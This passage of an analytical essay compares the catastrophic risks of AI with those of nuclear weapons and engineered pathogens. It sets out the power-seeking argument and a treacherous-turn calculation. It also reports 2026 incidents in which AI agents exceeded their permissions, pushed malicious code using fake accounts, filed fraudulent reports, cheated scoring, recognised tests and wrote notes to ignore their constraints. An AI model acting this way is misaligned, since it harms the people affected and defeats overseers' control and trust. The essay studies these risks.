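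Narrower fears are easier to settle. Suppose a model's files take up 2 terabytes and the only connection out of the building carries 1 megabyte a second. Copying the files out would take about 23 days, however clever the thief or the model is. That limits one way for the model to escape, unless someone finds another connection or shrinks the files.

### Which differences matter

Most scholarly comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons are about how to control AI. Hatz included only works that draw lessons for governing AI or reducing its risks, so her 43 works don't show which technology experts consider more dangerous. The works apply ideas such as deterrence to AI, or draw lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Some cite such plans to show that governments once took radical proposals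 seriously. These lessons can be useful even if AI is much less or much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. To compare the dangers, we have to ask how each difference between the two technologies changes the likely harm.

AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons in some ways. Nuclear weapons that can destroy cities are already built, and governments can launch many of them within minutes. To kill large numbers of people, an AI system would have to work through something else, such as a virus, a power grid, an army or people it had persuaded, and each of these gives defenders a chance to stop it. AI also needs computers and electricity, and an operator who notices a problem in time can switch a system off, while nobody can recall a missile after launch. Switching a system off is less effective if copies are running elsewhere.

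CISAC argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, because it could disrupt many connected systems at once. Such indirect harm can be large. In the four wars above, hunger threatens 9 to 18 times as many people as the explosions kill. But nuclear winter has a single physical cause, soot, which scientists can model at least roughly, while the social effects of AI have no comparable cause.

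Other differences mainly concern policy. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. This changes who the rules must bind, but private ownership does not make a system more destructive, and the Chernobyl disaster happened at a state-run reactor. Private ownership adds to the danger only if companies take risks that governments would not, and governments have raced each other too. Treaties on software are hard to verify, which is also a problem of control, though weak control can make harm more likely.

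The number of people who must agree to a dangerous step may matter more than who owns the technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and compares this to the power that heads of AI companies have over releasing their models. The comparison is fair as a warning about concentrated power, but the consequences differ. A launch could kill millions within half an hour, while a released model does harm only through what people later do with it or what it later does itself.

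One difference that makes AI more dangerous is that it spreads more easily. Bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, and training the largest AI models requires advanced chips, all of which are scarce. But a second bomb needs as much material as the first, whereas anyone with a trained model's files can copy them. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) documents how Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project. Even with that help, the Soviet Union didn't test its own bomb until 1949, because it had to build the factories. Someone who steals a model needs only enough computers to run it. Klyman and Piliero add that removing a model's safeguards by further training is easy and cheap.

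Dangerous uses are also harder to separate from useful ones in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check that enrichment stays below that level. Klyman and Piliero see no comparable threshold in AI, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Banning a dangerous capability would often mean banning a useful one too, which is one reason such capabilities are likely to spread.

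Deterrence also works less well for AI. A nuclear attack is obvious, and its victims would probably know whom to strike back at. The threat of retaliation restrains governments because they have cities to lose. Someone who uses AI to attack a power grid or spread a disease may stay anonymous, and a misaligned AI system has no cities to retaliate against. Governments can still threaten one another's AI projects, so deterrence between states may survive in some form.

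The most important difference is that a nuclear weapon does nothing unless people launch it. In 1962 and 1983 the people involved prevented a launch by holding back. If an AI agent starts doing something harmful during a task, somebody has to notice and step in to stop it. People can reduce this risk by making agents ask permission before serious actions, but each pause loses some of the speed that people use agents for.

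This difference also affects the risk of extinction. Soot from burning cities would thin out after some years, whether or not anyone had survived in New Zealand. An AI agent that aimed to kill everyone could look for survivors and adapt to their defences, though it would need abilities that no present system is known to have.

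## Biotechnology: a danger that can copy itself

Biotechnology, the use and alteration of living things for practical ends, poses a hazard that nuclear weapons do not. A pathogen, meaning a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease, makes more of itself in the bodies it infects, so the harm need not match the effort of releasing it. An attacker with nuclear weapons needs about ten times as many bombs to destroy ten cities as to destroy one.

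In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, infected two rabbits on his walled estate with myxomatosis, a viral disease, to rid his land of rabbits. By the end of 1954 the disease had killed about 90% of the wild rabbits in France and had reached Britain.

### Ten generations

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If one person starts an outbreak and R stays the same, the average number of new cases in generation n is Rⁿ. At five days per generation, the ten generations in this table take 50 days.

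| R | New cases in the tenth generation | All cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | about 5 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 171 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 88,573 |

Raising R from 2 to 3 multiplies the total by 43. The number of people infected at the start matters much less. With an R of 2, starting with ten cases instead of one only brings the epidemic forward by 3.3 generations, or about 17 days. Growth slows as fewer people remain who can catch the disease. In the simplest model, an epidemic with an R of 2 eventually infects about 80% of the population, whether it began with one case or a thousand, although a single case may infect nobody and never start an epidemic.

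By the same arithmetic, defenders can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection. They only have to bring R below 1, which means preventing more than half of infections if R is 2 and more than two-thirds if it is 3. Health officials ended the 2003 SARS epidemic this way, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after about 8,000 cases and 774 deaths.

Pathogens also depend on living hosts. When Australia released the myxomatosis virus in 1950, it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon replaced it because rabbits that lived longer infected more others. The surviving rabbits also bred resistant young, and rabbits did not die out in Australia or in France, where the virus also spread. A human disease might not become milder, but killing its hosts would leave fewer to infect, and to cause extinction it would still have to reach every isolated community.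 A pandemic could therefore cause a global catastrophe much more easily than extinction.

### A broken treaty and three outbreaks

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in March 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

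The programme was easier to hide than a bomb factory because vaccine makers need much of the same equipment as weapon makers. Biology has no equivalent of a limit on uranium enrichment, because biologists may have a good reason to grow a dangerous germ, such as making a vaccine against it. Finding the germ therefore doesn't prove a violation. Negotiators spent years designing inspections for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the treaty still has none.

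In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the outbreak did not spread beyond the people exposed to the spores.

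Influenza does pass between people, and in 1977 a strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union that was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, so this one had probably been kept frozen in the years between. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a trial of a live-virus vaccine. In 2015, Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall judged the vaccine trial more likely. The illness was fairly mild and mostly affected people under about 25, because older people had already been exposed to similar viruses. Even so, it killed 700,000 people by one widely cited estimate, more than three times the higher estimate for the two atomic bombs. Descendants of the strain circulated until 2009.

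In 2004 SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died, before quarantine stopped the outbreak. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that accidents happen "with some regularity" even in high-containment laboratories, because people make mistakes and equipment fails. The number of accidents is a poor guide to the expected harm, because a single escape of a germ that spreads well can do more harm than hundreds of others.

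### A bet on biological disaster

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that one case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties in six months. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. COVID-19 may have been one, if the virus escaped from a laboratory. Rees argued that thousands or even millions of people would soon be able to cause a biological disaster, and that laws would restrain them no better than drug laws restrain drug users.

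COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties, but Rees could win only if human error or malice had caused it. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that the two men had not agreed on rigorous criteria because neither had expected the cause to be so unclear. They later adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, co-author of a book that takes the laboratory-leak theory seriously, Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies called a leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. As that deadline approached, none had done so.

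Pinker therefore expected to win, but he told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 60%. Rees also thought a leak was more likely than not. Under the rule, Pinker was about to get the money even though both men thought Rees was probably right about what had happened.

A later deadline might not have helped. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of the pandemic. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group said that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a leak without data China had not supplied. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, formerly the US government's leading expert on infectious diseases, had revived the debate in July 2026.

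Where biotechnology ranks among technologies by the harm they have done depends on whether a research accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, about 70 times the higher estimate of deaths from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a research accident caused the pandemic, biotechnology has killed far more people than nuclear weapons have. If the virus came from an animal market, biotechnology's main role in the pandemic was to supply the vaccines.

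Even with a clear result, we would have learned little about the risk. If the chance of a disaster by 2020 had been 30%, Pinker would still have had a 70% chance of winning. Rees did not change his mind, and wrote in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) that a small group, or even one person, could use biological or computer technology to devastate the world.

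### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. He delayed the experiment after colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

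Researchers observed the voluntary moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules in 1976.

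The feared accidents did not happen. In 1979 government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special approval. By then, diabetics were injecting human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

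Some people cite Asilomar as evidence that early fears about a technology are usually exaggerated, and others cite it as evidence that precaution works. The lack of accidents while the rules were strict fits both views. The years after the rules were relaxed provide better evidence, because thousands of laboratories then worked with less containment. If strict containment had been preventing epidemics, some should have followed. None did, unless COVID-19 came from such an experiment. This is strong evidence against the original fear about ordinary gene splicing, but not against fears about altering germs that are already dangerous.

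A precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger later turns out not to exist. The moratorium may have been sensible because nobody in 1974 knew how dangerous the experiments were. Suppose there had been a 1-in-1,000 chance that the experiments would kill a million people. The expected loss would have been 1,000 lives, while the moratorium delayed some research by about seven months.

One false alarm is also weak evidence about early fears in general. In June 1974, a month before Berg's appeal, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this, but in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Warnings about leaded petrol in the 1920s were also right, but the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the air was wrong. To find out how often such fears are exaggerated,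 somebody would have to list the warnings before knowing how they turned out, instead of relying on famous cases.

Asilomar also dealt only with accidents. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme later used the new genetic techniques.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists now face a similar decision about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. A laboratory might make one in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*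 (Glickstein, 2026).

In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of them had previously hoped to make such bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to reversed ones. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them away. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the animals and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror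 images.

The group could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. If the bacteria established themselves in soil and water, bringing R below 1 among people would not end the infections, because people would keep catching them from the environment. New drugs might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. If this worst case is possible, mirror bacteria could threaten human survival far more than an ordinary pandemic, since they would not need human hosts.

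Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would do so well. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, molecular biologist Andrew Ellington says they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop at which participants disagreed about how immune systems would react and whether the organisms could live in the wild. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them, but the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Researchers can safely test some immune responses by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

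Because of that difference, scientists worry much more about mirror organisms than about mirror molecules. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they may make longer-lasting medicines. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* calls the risks of the molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

The warning has had some effect. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. Several American funders now refuse to support such work, and by July 2026 no research group was known to be pursuing it (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Participants at a 2025 conference named after the Asilomar meeting signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's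 bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but by February 2026 the major scientific bodies had not adopted one.

Scientists also disagree about where a ban on mirror life should begin. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some would forbid mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the structures that make proteins in cells. Others want to use them to make medicines. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working openly with China, because secrecy would be impractical and might start a race that everyone should avoid.

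Mirror bacteria should be easier to give up than AI. WHO sees few benefits in them beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, since chemists could make the useful molecules without them. A society that gave up advanced AI would lose much more, so restraint is harder with AI even if the two are equally dangerous.

### Copying a virus and copying an AI system

AI models spread more like pathogens than bombs because people can copy them so easily. A company that has published a model's files cannot recall them, just as Armand-Delille could not have recalled his virus. AI and biotechnology also both have peaceful uses that are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. AI could also help people develop biological weapons, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Catastrophic AI misuse*.

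Viruses and AI systems differ in what each new copy needs. An infected person's body supplies everything a virus needs to reproduce, whereas an AI system needs a computer that somebody owns, pays for and can switch off. Suppose each running copy of a model needs eight specialised chips. After ten doublings, one copy would have become 1,024, which is also the number of new infections in the tenth generation of an epidemic where each person infects two others on average. Those copies would occupy 8,192 chips, and the chips' owners would probably notice.

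Smaller programs have spread much more easily. In January 2003 a program called Slammer copied itself across the internet, at first doubling the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines, much too fast for anyone to step in. But Slammer was only 376 bytes and could run on ordinary servers. A model whose files fill 2 terabytes is about five billion times larger. Size and hardware will be less of an obstacle if developers fit dangerous abilities into smaller models, or if powerful chips become common.

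A pathogen can evolve around a vaccine, as influenza does, but only because some random changes happen to help it spread. It cannot predict what doctors will do next or hold back until they stop looking. Doctors can therefore publish a treatment without the publication helping the pathogen evade it. Publishing a method for catching misbehaving AI agents is riskier, because a later system may learn the method from its training data and evade it.

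## The argument that AI is a new kind of danger

A virus cannot plan, but an AI agent can, at least for the length of a task. The best-known argument that AI is a new kind of danger starts from this difference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Joseph Carlsmith, also a philosopher, broke it into explicit steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, made the most alarming case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Put together, the argument has five premises:

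1. AI systems can pursue goals through their own actions.
2. They may come to exceed people in the abilities that give people control of the world.
3. Nobody can yet reliably set an AI system's goals, or check what they are.
4. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction.
5. AI pays better the more capable it becomes, up to an unknown threshold where it turns deadly, so developers keep going.

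The conclusion is that AI's worst case is both worse and likelier than that of earlier technologies.

### Goals and abilities

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that make plans, carry them out, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power over it. Today's agents already plan and change course when something fails. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a system doesn't have to be conscious to be a threat. A chess program can beat its opponent without feeling anything about winning. This is a reply to people who object that a computer can't have goals because it wants nothing.

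The objection that an agent's goals are short-lived is harder to answer. An agent that books a flight stops when it has the ticket, and a model that does a thousand such jobs may have no aim common to them all. Carlsmith's argument would not apply if developers built only systems like this. But customers will pay more for agents that can work alone for weeks, and a capable enough system could do great harm in one long task.

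Bostrom begins his case for the second premise by comparing people with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do, and he attributes this to a modest difference in brains. If machines surpassed us in the same way, our survival would depend on them. The abilities he lists as mattering most include strategy, persuasion, hacking, research and making money, so superhuman skill at chess alone would not be enough.

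But people needed more than brains to gain control of the world. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for about 96% of that time everyone lived by hunting and gathering. People gained most of their power later, by accumulating knowledge and tools and by organising large societies. An AI system would start with much of what people have written down, and all its copies could use whatever one of them learned. It could skip much of that slow accumulation, but it would still depend on physical work. Even a factory with a superhuman design would need builders, materials and months of construction, and slow adoption could cause further delay.

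Rendall and colleagues discuss two further doubts raised by the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with measures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and they give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it gives no reason to think the danger is likely.

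### Setting goals and correcting them

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as grown, not crafted. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, score what it does, and change the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than writing a goal into the program. Rendall and colleagues explain that this process rewards a system's behaviour but leaves the reasons for it largely unknown, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. If developers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, they may get an agent that writes good code, or one that gets code past the tests by any available means, and the two look the same until the second finds a way to cheat.

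The best evidence against this premise is that training usually works. Chatbots mostly do what people ask and refuse many dangerous requests, and developers have made many faults rarer. Developers can learn something about their methods from these weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with them doesn't guarantee the methods will work on the first system able to overpower people, when a failure could be final.

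Checking a system's goals is also difficult. According to Rendall and colleagues, the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

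Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would work out the right values for itself. That would require all sufficiently intelligent beings to reach the same moral conclusions, which other philosophers dispute. The superintelligence would also have to act on those conclusions, and many intelligent people don't do what they know is right.

The fourth premise relies on an argument that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and Bostrom developed. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources. Even without any fear of death or hatred of people, a system designed only to prove theorems would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't prove theorems when it is off.

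But a system with a reason to resist correction may still do better by accepting it. Suppose it would achieve a share c of its aim if it accepted correction, all of it if it resisted and won, and none of it if it resisted and lost. If its chance of winning is p, resisting achieves an average share of p, so the system does better by resisting only when p is greater than c. A system whose goals are nearly right, so that correction would leave it 90% of what it aims for, needs a better than 90% chance of winning. If its goals are so wrong that correction would leave it 1%, a 2% chance is enough.

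The same calculation explains what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A weak system with bad goals would cooperate as long as p was below c, and stop once it was strong enough to win. We could learn little about its goals from its good behaviour in the meantime. But the calculation applies only if the system makes such long-term comparisons, and a system trained to stop whenever someone tells it to might never make them.

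Some test results are reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Anthropic's Mythos Preview nor its Opus 4.7 model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised the tests. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

### The enrichment analogy

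Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs mainly use, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and about 90% for weapons. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares use enrichment in an analogy for AI development. They imagine nuclear power stations that become more profitable as their uranium is enriched further, until at some unknown level it explodes and ignites the atmosphere, killing everyone. In their scenario, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and each explains that it would rather take part than watch.

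Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy to show why they think AI is unusual, which is that the improvements that attract customers may also make a system dangerous. They point out that investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses, and that private companies are not competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons. Real power stations make their money using uranium enriched far less than a bomb needs.

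An example with invented numbers shows why the companies would keep going. Suppose the deadly threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 levels of enrichment, and five companies will reach level 40 whatever the sixth does. The chance that everyone dies is then 40%. If the sixth company also goes to level 40, it earns a profit without adding to the risk, because the others would cross any threshold up to that level anyway. Going on to level 41 adds one percentage point of risk, which falls on the whole world, while the company keeps the extra profit. All six may therefore continue even if each would prefer that they all stopped.

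AI differs from the imaginary uranium in ways that make the outlook less bleak. Physics would fix the uranium's threshold, but developers may be able to raise AI's threshold by improving how they train and contain their systems. There may also be no sharp threshold. If AI agents cause increasingly large accidents before they become capable of a catastrophe, people will get warnings, and profits may fall as customers lose trust. But customers can only punish failures they notice, such as visibly deleted files. A company may lose no business if its agents hide their mistakes well. Market pressure could then leave developers with systems that look more trustworthy than they are.

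### Whether only AI combines the dangerous features

Some of the features that worry Bostrom, Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares existed before AI. Pathogens copy themselves, corporations pursue goals, and automated warning systems act within moments.

| | Copies itself | Plans towards a goal | Acts too fast for people to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | yes | no | no |
| Corporation | no | yes | rarely |
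| Missile-warning system | no | no | yes, but it only raises the alarm |
| Slammer, the 2003 computer worm | yes | no | yes |
| AI agent | if it can get enough chips | yes, within a task | often |

Corporations are the best evidence that people can live with powerful planners whose goals differ from society's. A company may pursue profit in ways that few of its employees would choose for themselves, and it can lobby against the rules meant to correct it. Refiners sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors first warned about it. But a corporation acts through people, who need air and food like everyone else, can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and think no faster than the officials who regulate them. A company run entirely by AI agents would lack these limits.

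Automated weapons can act on a warning as well as give it. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The Soviet Union built this system in the 1980s to order a nuclear strike if an attack had killed its leaders or cut them off. By most accounts, the designers considered a fully automatic version but left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. Even a fully automatic version could only have done the one thing it was built to do, whereas an AI agent can look for another way to reach its goal when the first one fails.

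No earlier technology combined all three features. The nearest precedent is our own species, which multiplies, plans ahead, and changes the world faster than most animals can adapt. People have wiped out many species, often without meaning to, by clearing their habitat. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared a superintelligence to engineers who don't hate ants but whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill.

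The combination matters because people have usually controlled dangerous things by exploiting their limitations. A virus cannot plan a response to a new vaccine, and companies move slowly enough that regulators can take years to write a rule. The computer that falsely warned Stanislav Petrov of an American missile attack in 1983 could not launch missiles itself. None of these advantages would help much against a system that could copy itself, plan and act quickly. Current AI agents have only some of these abilities.

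### What AI agents did in 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI systems acted against instructions or without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money. A system that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

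Forlini quotes a likely explanation from Yoshua Bengio, who was writing about an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If a scoring program doesn't notice that an agent has cheated, the agent still gets its reward, and training makes similar cheating more likely. This is the problem in the third premise, where the developer wants an agent that does the task honestly but rewards one that appears to have done it.

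AISI found more misbehaviour in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet (Civil Service World, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

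Human mistakes explain part of what happened. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions had also ruled out the intended solution, making the exercise nearly impossible to complete within the rules. Anthropic found that in four other incidents, testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. These errors gave the agents the opportunity to do harm but don't fully explain why the agents took it.

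In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in a simulation to look for the rest of the explanation. They edited the model's summary of its own work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said doing so would harm real people.

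These replays began when the model was about to submit the malicious code, so they measure how readily a model abandons a plan, not how often it would form one. The gap between a model's answers and its actions is still important, because developers can't judge what an agent will do by asking it.

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, did not attack in these replays. Constantin reports that newer models also began the attack far less often in Anthropic's own replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from Opus 5.5 recognising that it might be in a test. If they are right, the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use than in tests.

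In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in safety tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model could complete harder tasks without help than OpenAI's earlier models could. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to act without permission. So more capable models do not automatically behave better, although the newer Anthropic models show that ability and behaviour can improve together.

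The events of 2026 best support the first and third of the five premises: agents do pursue goals through actions that nobody planned, and developers can't yet set those goals reliably. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

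The evidence that AI systems will resist correction is weaker. In most published cases, an agent broke a rule to finish a task that people had given it, rather than to preserve itself or gain lasting power. A few cases come closer to resistance. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. An agent that breaks rules to complete a task could still end up resisting correction if it treated an operator's attempt to stop it as another obstacle.

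The evidence on profit is mixed. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which a company that cared only about short-term profit might not have done. But Zeff also reports that OpenAI turned to the safety of future models it expects to be even more capable, so it was still moving towards whatever threshold there may be.

None of these incidents shows that AI will surpass people in the abilities that matter for controlling the world. They also don't show how often agents misbehave, because companies decide which cases to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue, contains 24 cases from public documents, most of which the evaluator believes happened in real use rather than in tests. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of the cases, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. A company that published nothing would have no cases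 in such a catalogue. A review by Anthropic gives some indication of how rare serious cases are. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude found the four known incidents and no others as bad, though it may have missed some.

### How much of the argument has to be right

Even if all five premises are true, extinction follows only if the system's wrong goals conflict with human survival and people fail to stop it. A system whose only goal was to win every chess tournament might be a nuisance, while one that needed all the world's farmland for solar panels would be a catastrophe.

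Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about every step of the argument. They think a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to argue that there is no risk, but they don't justify an estimate as high as Yudkowsky and Soares's.

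Someone can be much less confident in the AI argument than its proponents are and still conclude that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The higher of Luke Oman's estimates gives such a war a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, so the risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose a sceptic gives each of the seven steps in the AI argument a 40% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The risk from AI is then 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 600, which is more than 160 times as high. At 20% for each step, it is about 1 in 78,000, close to the figure for nuclear war.

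So a person can think the argument about AI is probably wrong and still believe that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. This comparison covers only extinction, and nuclear war could still be the more likely cause of a global catastrophe, or of a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The result also depends on every step in the argument having a substantial chance, because a single step with a one-in-a-million chance would make the whole risk negligible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI catastrophe a "speculative risk" because its probability may be exactly zero.

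## The argument that AI is a normal technology

In April 2025, Knight Columbia, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep under control, its effects will arrive over decades, and the ways people made other technologies safer will mostly work for AI too. They also consider electricity and the internet normal, and they expect AI to be just as transformative.

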